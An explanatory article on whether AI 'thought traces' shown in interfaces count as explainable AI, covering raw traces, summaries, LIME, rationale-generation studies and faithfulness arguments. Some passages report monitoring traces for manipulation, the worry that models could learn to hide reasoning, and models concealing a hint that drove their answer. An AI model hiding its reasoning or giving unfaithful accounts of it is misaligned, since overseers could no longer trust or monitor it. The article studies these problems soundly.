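# Displayed AI reasoning in user interfaces: whether "thought traces" are a form of explainable AI

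## What an AI's displayed thinking is and how it reaches the screen

Many AI products display text that they present as the AI's thinking. The text may scroll past while the user waits for an answer, or stay available afterwards. *Stream of Thought*, an entry in Shape of AI's catalogue of interface designs, describes the usual form as a bounded box that hides most of its details until the user clicks. Companies label the contents "thinking", "reasoning" or "thoughts". *Thought trace* is a general name for any text that an interface presents as the AI's thinking, whatever its origin.

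Interest in such text draws on two ideas, explainable AI and calibrated trust. Explainable AI is a set of methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced its outputs. Calibrated trust is high where the AI is right and low where it is wrong. A user might reasonably hope that a thought trace would serve both, but designers sometimes have a different aim. Shape of AI recommends visible traces partly because they make a system "easier to trust", and a display could increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

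Whether the hope is justified depends on three questions that people often merge: whether the text matches what produced the answer, whether it gives good reasons for the answer, and how it affects the reader's judgment. A text can give good reasons for an answer without having played any part in producing it, and a text with bad reasons can still persuade a reader who doesn't check them. All three questions are hard to answer without knowing where the displayed text came from, because products put text from quite different sources in the same box.

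### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the response. Each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so only text that comes before the answer can affect it.

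A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write intermediate text before it answers. That text is the model's *raw trace*, or chain of thought. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts its length at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The training relies on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever patterns of output earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reported that the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Accuracy also rose when o1 used more computation to think before answering. The intermediate text therefore seems to help the model solve hard problems, but these results don't show whether any particular sentence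 in it helps.

A raw trace is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer, as the software developer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026. Markers separate the trace from the answer, and a program sends the trace to a separate stream. The company that runs the model can then display that stream, condense it or withhold it.

The process has a compact mathematical form. Let x be the question, t the trace and y the answer. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *CRAFT*, write it as

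p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model first samples a trace t from p(t | x), the probabilities of the possible traces given the question x. It then samples an answer y from p(y | x, t), the probabilities of the possible answers given the question and that trace. By the chain rule, the product of the two is the joint probability of the trace and answer, and the rule would hold equally with t and y exchanged. The trace can influence the answer because the model samples the trace first, but the trace has no influence if p(y | x, t) is the same for every t. An explanation written after the answer cannot influence it, because the answer is already fixed.

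The order of sampling also doesn't establish where the content of a trace comes from, as Gajjar and Shah's own method illustrates. To train small models for mobile networks to reason before classifying network traffic, they gave a larger model each example with its correct label and had it write a trace justifying that label. They kept the trace only if the larger model could recover the label from the example and trace alone, then trained the small models on the traces they kept. In use, a small model writes its trace before its answer, but it learned to write traces from a model that already had the answer.

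### One question, five displays

A user might ask an AI for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm by the Pythagorean theorem, so the perimeter is 30 cm. The table gives made-up wording for five texts that a product might show beside that answer.

| Form | What the user might read | Who writes it, and when | Did the model condition the answer on it? |
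|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Legs 5 and 12. Squares 25 + 144 = 169, root is 13. So 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Units cm." | The answering model, before the answer | Yes |
| Reasoning summary | "Using the Pythagorean theorem to find the missing side, then adding up the sides." | Typically a second model, working from the raw trace | No, only on the raw trace behind it |
| Log of plans and tool calls | "Plan: find hypotenuse, add sides. Ran calculator: √(5² + 12²) = 13." | The answering model writes the plan and the call, and the tool returns the result, all before the answer | Yes, where the log reproduces them unaltered |
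| Post-hoc explanation | "I found the hypotenuse, 13 cm, with the Pythagorean theorem and added the three sides." | The answering model or another one, after the answer | No |
| Statement of intentions | "I aim to be supportive and keep this easy to follow." | Varies: the answering model, a summarising model or the product's designer | Only if it stood in the answering model's own text before the answer |

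The raw trace in the table is tidier than many real ones. A real trace for the triangle might add 5 and 12, give 17 as the perimeter, and only then bring in the missing side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, displayed raw traces for a time. Its *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) warned users to expect "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts", and said the traces would sound more detached than Claude's answers because the company had not applied its usual character training to them. Even an untidy raw trace is the exact text on which the model conditioned its answer, though some models do less of their reasoning in readable text.

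A *reasoning summary* is a shortened or rewritten version of the raw trace, made for display. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, explains that a different model writes the summary and that the answering model never receives it. The summary and the answer are therefore produced separately from the same trace. If the raw trace contained the false total of 17, the answering model had that error in its input, but the summary may omit it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users who cannot read the raw trace cannot check this. The sample summary in the table also omits the number 13 and describes the method without showing any arithmetic the reader could check.

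Logs combine text from the model with output from tools. The model writes the plan and the request to the calculator, but the calculator computes the 13, the only item in the table that no language model generated. Shape of AI advises designers to keep plans, completed steps and supporting evidence visibly separate, so that users can tell whether a file or citation came from a completed step or one the AI only proposed. Several recent Claude models also write *progress updates* between tool calls. These look like log entries, but Anthropic describes them as notes for the person watching rather than as reasoning. The interface receives a summary of each note, while the model continues from the full version. Under the setting that returns summaries of everything, progress updates and summarised reasoning arrive in the same format, so a developer cannot tell them apart.

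An AI typically gives a *post-hoc explanation* when the user asks how it got its answer. The information available to the model at that point differs between systems. Older Claude models, and OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6, by default dropped the raw trace once the user sent a new message, so the model had to reconstruct an account from the question and the answer. Anthropic's newer models mostly keep earlier traces in the input, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar default for GPT-5.6. An explanation could therefore draw on the trace or be a reconstruction, and for the triangle the two might be identical. A model that had reproduced 13 from the many textbook triangles with sides 5, 12 and 13 could also write the same sentence about the Pythagorean theorem. The sentence would correctly justify the answer in all these cases.

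The statement of intentions doesn't mention triangles, and it would fit an answer of 34 cm just as well. Such lines appear in real displays. OpenAI's sample reasoning summary for a question about the capital of France includes the words "I'll aim to focus on delivering a clear and direct answer". A similar line might come from a short preamble, which OpenAI suggests developers use to show some text before the longer reasoning starts. If the answering model wrote the line before its answer, the line could have affected the answer, though more plausibly its tone than the number 30. Its effect on the user has to be tested by experiment.

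### What companies have chosen to show

OpenAI hid o1's raw trace from the start, in September 2024, and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the trace for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model is free to write anything in it, so it did not want to train the trace to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the trace might contain things the company did not want users to read, so it hid the trace. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

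For a few months, other developers showed their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with the full trace visible. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* groups R1 with Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models that show their reasoning by design. According to Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, developers could request the thoughts themselves, though these could be "quite verbose".

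Anthropic began showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace "in raw form" on 24 February 2025. Its announcement listed trust as the first benefit, because watching the model's thinking would make its answers easier to understand and check. The same post reported that, in Anthropic's results so far, models "very often" based decisions on factors that did not appear in their traces. Anthropic also worried that attackers could study the traces to find ways around the model's safeguards. A more speculative concern was that a model might learn during training that its trace would be displayed, and start hiding some of its reasoning. Like OpenAI in its point about monitoring, Anthropic saw a risk that showing the trace to an audience would make it less informative. It called the feature a research preview and did not commit to keeping it.

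The preview lasted only until the next generation, Claude 4, when Anthropic's API (the interface developers use to build products on a model) began returning a summary instead of the full trace. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives the purpose as "preventing misuse".

The companies have since described at length one kind of misuse, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Raw traces are useful for this because they contain the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic said that part of Moonshot's campaign tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence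 Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported attempts to obtain the full reasoning of Google's Gemini models and noted that users typically receive a summary.

By late 2026 the three companies' rules for developers looked much alike. OpenAI does not expose raw traces through its API. Developers have to request a summary, and may have to verify their organisation first. OpenAI's guide to these rules dates from the GPT-5.5 generation, but the newer GPT-6 models keep their predecessors' API features. OpenAI hid the raw traces of the earlier o3 and o4-mini "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. The exception is gpt-oss, whose published weights let anyone run the model and read its raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out the same feature for models on the company's own servers "for the time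 being".

Anthropic is even more restrictive. No setting returns the raw trace, and its newest models return no thinking text unless a developer turns on the summary. The company recommends leaving the summary off in products that do not show thinking to users, mainly so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Each response includes an encrypted copy of the full trace, which lets the model use its earlier reasoning later in the conversation without anyone else being able to read it. On several models, requests that try to extract the internal reasoning into the answer may be refused.

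For its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, Google likewise offers summaries on request and states that the API outputs only the summary. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, each thought step includes an encrypted record, which is always present, and a summary, which may be empty. However, Google Cloud tells business customers that its Agent Studio lets them view "the full thinking process". This may mean the full summary, but a customer could easily take it to mean the raw trace.

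These rules limit what developers can obtain. Within those limits, a product's designers choose what users see, and may show a summary, a running list of steps, or only a line of status text. In the examples that Shape of AI collects, ChatGPT displays reasoning and references as it works, and its research mode stores the record in a side panel for later review.

The companies' reasons for withholding raw traces mostly concern misuse, rivals and monitoring. None of the reasons is that a summary gives a truer account of how the model reached its answer. Yet Google treats the summary as an explanation when it advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summary to see how Gemini "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion".

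## How explanations inside an interface differ from offline explanation methods

Researchers in explainable AI were building explanation methods well before products began to display a model's thinking. Most of those methods run as a separate analysis, usually for engineers or auditors. A streamed trace reaches the person who asked the question, often while they wait for the answer.

### Local or global, built-in or post-hoc

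*Local explanations* concern one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while *global explanations* describe how a model behaves across many cases. Methods also differ in where the explanation comes from. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which includes a taxonomy of methods for analysing tissue images, calls a method intrinsic, or built-in, if the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A post-hoc method applies a separate procedure to a trained model. The taxonomy also separates methods that need access to a network's internals from model-agnostic ones, which need only its inputs and outputs. How a method is classified on one of these distinctions does not determine how it is classified on the others.

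For offline methods, "post-hoc" means after training, whereas a post-hoc explanation in a chat product comes after a particular answer. A raw trace is post-hoc in neither sense, because the model writes it while working toward the answer. This makes it closer to built-in explainability, but it differs from linear models and decision trees, which *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the usual examples. A decision tree's branches fully determine its output, but a language model's answer may not depend on its raw trace.

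Explanations also differ in their intended readers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches global methods with developers and validators, and local methods with the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a different pattern in practice, based on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. No interviewee reported deploying a global method. Their organisations used local methods mostly to help machine learning engineers check models before release, though a few loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also received local explanations. Organisations kept these explanations from end users partly because they often conflicted with expert opinion and some were hard to compute in real time.

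A "localized" explanation may be one that concerns a single output or one that appears at the point of use. A list of reasons for one refused loan, filed with an auditor, is a local explanation, but it is *offline* because a separate analysis produced it and the applicant never sees it. A permanent notice in a chat window that the assistant often gets dates wrong is an *in-interface* explanation, but it describes the model's general behaviour rather than one output. Thought traces are usually both local and in-interface, so it is easy to assume that they share the other properties of local methods in the research literature.

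### LIME, step by step

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a typical offline local method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. They reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME therefore makes many altered versions of the case and queries the model on each. It gives more weight to the versions closest to the original, then fits a simple model to the results. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

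L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model under study, and g comes from a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. The function π gives each altered case a weight according to its closeness to the original. L measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs on the altered cases, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use the squared error

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

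where z is an altered case and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which of the original features it keeps. They set Ω to zero if g uses no more than a chosen number of features and to infinity if it uses more, which simply caps the length of the explanation.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant with a low income and several missed payments a 0.68 probability of refusal. The method in the original paper removes words from a text or greys out patches of an image. Removing an income makes little sense, so this invented example replaces it with a typical applicant's value. With two features, there are only four versions. Each version z has the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D² is the number of swapped features and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Setting σ² to about 1.44 halves the weight with each swap.

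| Income | Missed payments | z′ | Refusal probability from the lender's model, f(z) | Weight, π(z) | Prediction of the simple model, g(z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's | Applicant's | (1, 1) | 0.68 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Applicant's | Typical | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Typical | Applicant's | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Typical | Typical | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Writing z′ as (z₁, z₂), the weighted sum that fits best is

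g(z′) = 0.02 + 0.22 z₁ + 0.42 z₂

Its weighted error is 1 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0036. An analyst would report that the missed payments raised the probability of refusal by about 42 percentage points and that the low income raised it by about 22. If the cap allowed only one feature, LIME would keep the missed payments and drop income, and the error would rise to 0.0278.

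### What an analyst can check, and where LIME goes wrong

Anyone who can query the lender's model can test whether the weights describe its behavior accurately. In the example, g is accurate for the applicant's own case but noticeably off when both features change. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered. These classifiers used at most ten features for any one product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

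An explanation can pass such tests even when the reasons it reveals are bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group viewed the predictions a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but the jump in mentions of snow suggests that the explanations caused most of it. They helped because they matched what the classifier used.

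LIME's results depend on choices that readers of the explanation rarely see. In the loan example, missed payments add 30 points to the risk of refusal for someone with a typical income and 48 for someone with a low one. LIME's figure of 42 is a compromise between the two that depends on the kernel width. A very narrow kernel would give 48 points for missed payments and 28 for income, while a very wide one would give 39 and 19. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the right width as still under discussion. A sensible width depends on how the model behaves near the case, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

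Chance also affects the result. The loan example could use every combination of features, but a form with 20 features has over a million combinations, so LIME has to draw a random sample. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same record from a breast cancer dataset, drawing 1,000 new samples and listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. This casts doubt on the view of Ribeiro and colleagues that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight.

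Other failures come from the form of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If a model's behaviour is highly irregular even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will describe it well. LIME can at least detect this, because the error L will be large.

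### LIME beside a streamed trace

A trace streamed to a user differs from a LIME explanation in almost every practical respect.

| | LIME, run offline | Trace streamed to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | As long as the analyst is willing to wait | The time the user spends waiting for the answer |
| Added cost | Often 1,000 or more queries per explanation | None for the raw trace, which the model writes anyway; a summary needs a second model |
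| Usual reader | An engineer or auditor | The person who asked |
| Language | Numerical weights on words or features | Ordinary sentences, often in the first person |
| Computed from | The model's outputs on altered inputs | The question and the text so far; for a summary, the raw trace |
| Who can test it | Anyone who can query the model repeatedly and score its outputs | The reader can check the stated reasoning; testing its influence on the answer takes more access |

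In principle, time matters less than the table might suggest. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could use LIME to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, so a lender with a small model could run it while the applicant waits. But explaining an image classifier's prediction took them about ten minutes.

LIME is expensive to use on large language models. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers at over $100, or about $2 each, because every explanation took 1,000 queries. With a reasoning model, each query would also produce its own trace. Liu and colleagues cut the cost by 88% by running LIME on cheaper models, after a statistical test that the resulting explanations were close enough to the originals. These explanations kept over 90% of the originals' fidelity,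 which measures how well LIME's simple model predicts the large model's outputs on altered inputs. LIME also needs to predict a number rather than text, so Liu and colleagues scored each new answer by its similarity in meaning to the original answer. A high weight on a word therefore shows that removing it changed the answer, but not in what way.

A trace has the advantage of being written in words. Most applicants would find "several missed payments" easier to use than a weight of 0.42, and engineers are not always good at translating such weights into words. In experiments with 194 participants on a graduate engineering course, *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) found that most wrote explanations for a medical device that nurses and patients could not follow. Policy guidance made participants more compliant with the policy but barely improved their explanations.

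The biggest difference is in how the explanations can be tested. LIME derives its weights by changing the model's input and observing how the output changes, and an auditor can repeat the experiment. The reader of a trace can check whether its reasons are good, for example by checking the Pythagorean theorem or adding up the sides of a triangle, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on them. One direct test of reliance is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but not when the company withholds the raw trace.

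### Real-time and self-reported

Whether an explanation is live and whether it is in the model's own words are separate properties, and all four combinations exist. People who contrast traces with offline methods often treat the two as one property.

| | Self-reported | Not self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A raw trace streamed as the model writes it | A live display of the model's internal activations |
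| Offline | A model's answers to an analyst's questions about how it decides | LIME, or an analysis of the model's internal computation |

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, built a display of a model's internal activations that updates during a conversation, without asking the model to describe itself. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, worked offline on circuit tracing, which maps how parts of a language model's network combine to produce one output. A person normally has to sort many small components into meaningful groups, which takes a long time, but Patel and colleagues had a language model do it. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals that required an intermediate fact, the model's groupings included one for that fact. An analyst might wait for such a map, but most chat users probably would not.

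Researchers often study self-reports without a live display. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. They separately asked each model whether each feature would raise, lower or not affect the prediction. They compared the replies with SHAP, a method related to LIME that divides credit for a prediction among its features by testing them in different combinations. SHAP took about 440 model calls for each loan. Depending on the model, replies matched SHAP on 25% to 50% of features, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. Asking for a reason as well raised the best score to 57%.

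These results are weak evidence about traces written while solving a problem. The models were asked about a feature's general effect without seeing a particular applicant, and SHAP's figures are themselves estimates. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to the names of the features, so that a word like "profit" prompted a positive reply regardless of how the model used the number. If so, the models produced a plausible general account instead of describing their own behaviour.

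Many displays fall between the categories. *EXAIM*, a design for clinical decision support, uses separate software to summarise the reasoning of a group of AI agents for the doctor as it streams. The display is live and draws on the agents' self-reports, but the doctor reads another program's summary of them. The same is true of the reasoning summaries in chat products.

### Reasons for a frog

A direct precursor of displayed thinking produced first-person explanations that were not self-reports. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog through traffic and across floating logs. They wanted the agent to give reasons for its moves that a non-expert could understand. The agent's actual reason might be that moving left had the highest expected reward in a table, so they proposed that it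 give the kind of explanation a person would have given for the same move. This would be fast enough for live use, but they acknowledged that it sacrificed accuracy about how the agent decides.

The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of moves and remarks. They used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate similar remarks for any situation, then trained a neural network of a type common in machine translation on the grammar's output. The network took in the move and the board before and after it, and produced a sentence. On three versions of the game, the sentence fitted the grammar's rule for that situation 69% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored 20% at best. These figures measure whether the remark suited the situation, not whether it matched the agent's decision process.

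Fifty-three people then watched three robots perform identically in a disguised version of the game. One gave reasons using the network's sentences, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People were least satisfied with the robot that displayed numbers and most satisfied with the one that gave reasons, which one participant said "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with real speech. The game paused for ten seconds after every move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the remark for the player to correct. Sixty players produced over 2,000 examples. The team trained two versions of the network, a focused one whose input was only a 7 × 7 window around the frog and a complete one whose input was the whole board. For one move to the right, the focused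 version generated an explanation about cars to the left and in front, while the complete version generated one about a more central position leaving more time to react.

In the first study, 128 people rated the generated reasons well above remarks drawn at random from the recordings, but below the best human ones. In the second, 65 people compared the two versions directly. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the complete version and 15 with the focused one. People also preferred the complete version for explaining a mistake (46 to 17) and an unexpected action (45 to 18). In their comments, they praised its detail and apparent foresight.

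Human players made the moves in these studies, and the network generated reasons for them afterwards, so the reasons did not describe any AI decision. Even so, one participant felt that the complete version gave "a much better picture of why it is making those decisions". Ehsan and colleagues had also found that an agent could learn to play well from a limited view of the board, so the longer reasons could mention parts of the board that such an agent never used. The studies found that people considered the reasons convincing and pleasant, but nobody tested whether the reasons helped people spot a bad move.

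### CopilotLens

An AI coding agent may change many files at once without making clear why. In *Beyond Autocomplete*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built CopilotLens, an explanation layer on top of the open-source coding agent Kilo Code. After the agent finishes a task, CopilotLens uses the result to reconstruct what the researchers call the agent's "thought process".

The display has two levels. A side panel summarises the purpose of each change to the files, and clicking a summary takes the programmer to the code. On request, a second AI analysis compares a particular change with the rest of the project. It lists existing files that probably influenced the change, points out coding conventions the change follows, and suggests other ways to do the job.

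Ye and colleagues considered explaining the model's internals in real time but decided against it. Such methods often need access that companies don't give to their strongest models, and they can slow the tool down. They also tend to explain single tokens, which are hard to relate to a programmer's goals. Their explanation layer works from the finished code instead, which avoids these problems and lets it work with any agent.

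It also limits what the explanation can establish. One design goal is to link each suggestion to the files and conventions "used in its generation", but an analysis of the output can only infer which were used. If the new code resembles an existing file, the agent may have read that file, or it may have written a common pattern from memory. The paper reports no user evaluation, so the hoped-for improvement in trust calibration is untested. A programmer can still open a linked file and check that the new code fits the project, which may be enough for a review. To find out whether the agent consulted the file, the programmer would need a log of the files it opened.

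## Whether displayed thinking counts as an explanation

A programmer who uses CopilotLens can get a sensible account of a code change without learning how the agent arrived at it. Whether that account is an explanation depends on what an explanation has to do, and people who argue about thought traces often have different requirements in mind.

### Four requirements

One possible requirement is that an explanation produces understanding in its audience. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and explaining as a transfer of knowledge that should enable the listener to understand the causes of an event. The question usually implies a comparison. Someone who asks why a program labelled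 a picture "beetle" may want to know why it did not choose "spider". The answer then needs to mention only that the animal has six legs, even though its eyes and wings also matter to the classification. Similarly, a user who expected the triangle's perimeter to be 17 cm needs to hear only that the third side counts too. A long trace may include that point without highlighting it. Miller therefore distinguishes explaining from displaying a chain of causes, which most lay users could not interpret.

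An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. The paper imagines a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when people act on the supposed causes, as a judge might after reading an explanation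 of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input for which it misdescribes the model. They ask instead for a way to grade faithfulness, perhaps by task or kind of input, that would show when a method is faithful enough to use.

An explanation might instead have to give good reasons for the answer. Miller calls this justification, which shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was made. The Pythagorean theorem justifies a perimeter of 30 cm whether or not the model used it. A reader with the right knowledge can check a justification without access to the model.

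Finally, somemight reserve the word "explanation" for text made in order to explain. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Miller quotes, described explaining as an act in which someone who has information about an event's causes "tries to convey it to someone else". On this view, a burglar's footprint does not explain the break-in, though a detective can use it to construct an explanation. A raw trace resembles the footprint if training rewarded the model only for correct answers. A reasoning summary fits this definition better, because companies produce it for people to read. But text made to explain can still be inaccurate. Miller points out that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing account than with the true cause.

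### The case for calling a trace an explanation

The argument in favour has three premises:

1. Explainable AI is whatever helps a user understand why a system produced a particular output.
2. A thought trace describes the steps that led to that output.
3. The model generates its answer from the trace.

If all three hold, showing the trace is an unusually convenient form of explainable AI. Google relies on similar reasoning when it advises users to study a summary to see how Gemini reached its conclusion.

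The definition of explainable AI leaves open what counts as understanding. If users only have to feel that they understand, the sentences generated for *Frogger* would qualify, even though human players had made the moves. If their understanding has to be correct, the definition requires the trace to be faithful. No experiment can decide which definition to adopt, but researchers must test readers to find out whether a trace improves a particular group's understanding.

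The premise that a trace describes the model's steps confuses describing a computation with being part of it. When a student writes 169 on paper and then takes its square root, the number is part of the working rather than a report about it. A raw trace may work in the same way. Some researchers argue that a model needs the text as a scratchpad on hard problems, so a reader who sees the trace sees part of the computation. This is probably the best reason to take raw traces seriously. But text can contribute to an answer without describing anything. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce filler such as rows of dots. The dots helped the models but would not show a reader how they reached their answers. Experiments are needed to establish how far the words in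 an ordinary trace contribute to the answer in the way they appear to.

The argument assumes that the answer comes from the trace. For a raw trace, this is true only in the sense that the model has the trace as input. Whether a different trace would have changed the answer has to be tested. The assumption is false for reasoning summaries and post-hoc explanations, because the model answers without them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly give developers summaries, so the argument as it stands doesn't cover most of what their users see.

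Those who consider displayed thinking an explanation can repair their argument by adding that the summary preserves whatever in the raw trace affected the answer. This empirical claim is plausible for a short, orderly trace but less plausible for one that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

### The case against

Barez and colleagues argue that a raw trace is not enough to explain a model's output, because an explanation must be faithful, many traces are not, and people cannot tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it. They would accept a simplified causal account instead of a record of every internal calculation, provided that it identifies the important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the answer.

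They divide this standard into four conditions, partly illustrated with the same triangle. *Causal relevance* applies to individual steps. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. *Causal dependence* requires the answer to result from the stated reasoning. Suppose the question about the triangle comes with a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. A model might work out the third side correctly, copy 32 from the hint into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. The trace would look like a calculation with a slip at the end, but the hint would have determined the answer.

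*Completeness* requires the trace to disclose all the critical causes, so that a reader can use it to predict what the model will do. *Soundness* requires the reasoning to meet the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but they contradict this by calling all four conditions jointly necessary. When LIME highlighted the snow behind a husky, it exposed an unsound reason for the label "wolf", and it was useful because it was faithful to that reason. Soundness is therefore a requirement for justification, not explanation. Dropping it does little to weaken the case against traces, since the other three conditions are demanding enough.

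The test for causal relevance can also miss a step that a model used if the model had another way to reach the same answer. Philosophers know this problem from other cases of causation. In Miller's example, one person unlocks a car with a key just before another presses the remote. The key unlocked the car, even though the remote would have done so anyway. Language models often have similar backup routes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. They conclude that the step had little causal effect. The result shows that the model didn't need the step, but it may still have used the step when it was there.

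The case against counting displayed thinking as an explanation has two main premises. The first is that traces often fail the conditions for an explanation. This is an empirical claim, and it rests largely on experiments in which models left out hints that had changed their answers. The second is that an explanation must be faithful, which is a claim about what explanations are for. Someone who mainly wants justification could accept every measurement and still reject this second premise. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but supports it with textbook medicine. A doctor could use the textbook reasoning to verify the diagnosis, but Barez and colleagues reply that the doctor might come to trust the system too much and that the account could hide systematic errors. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern effects on doctors and patients,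 so they also need evidence.

Their conclusion is milder than their title. They accept that a trace can be an explanation, or part of one, once other methods have validated it, and they want people to keep using traces for communication and monitoring.

### How much research relies on faithful traces

To find out how often researchers assume that traces are faithful, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought or a similar term. GPT-4o read excerpts from the papers and sorted them into five levels. The lowest level was for papers that made no claim about interpretability, and the highest was for those that relied on traces for safety or deployment. A paper's level depended on which of its claims would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation.

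By this test, 21.7% of the papers made central claims that depend on traces being faithful, 18.6% in their methods and 3.1% in arguments about safety or deployment. Another 15.2% showed traces to people as explanations but did not rely on them for anything else. Such central claims appeared in 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous systems and 3 of 13 in law and finance, though these groups are too small to give precise percentages.

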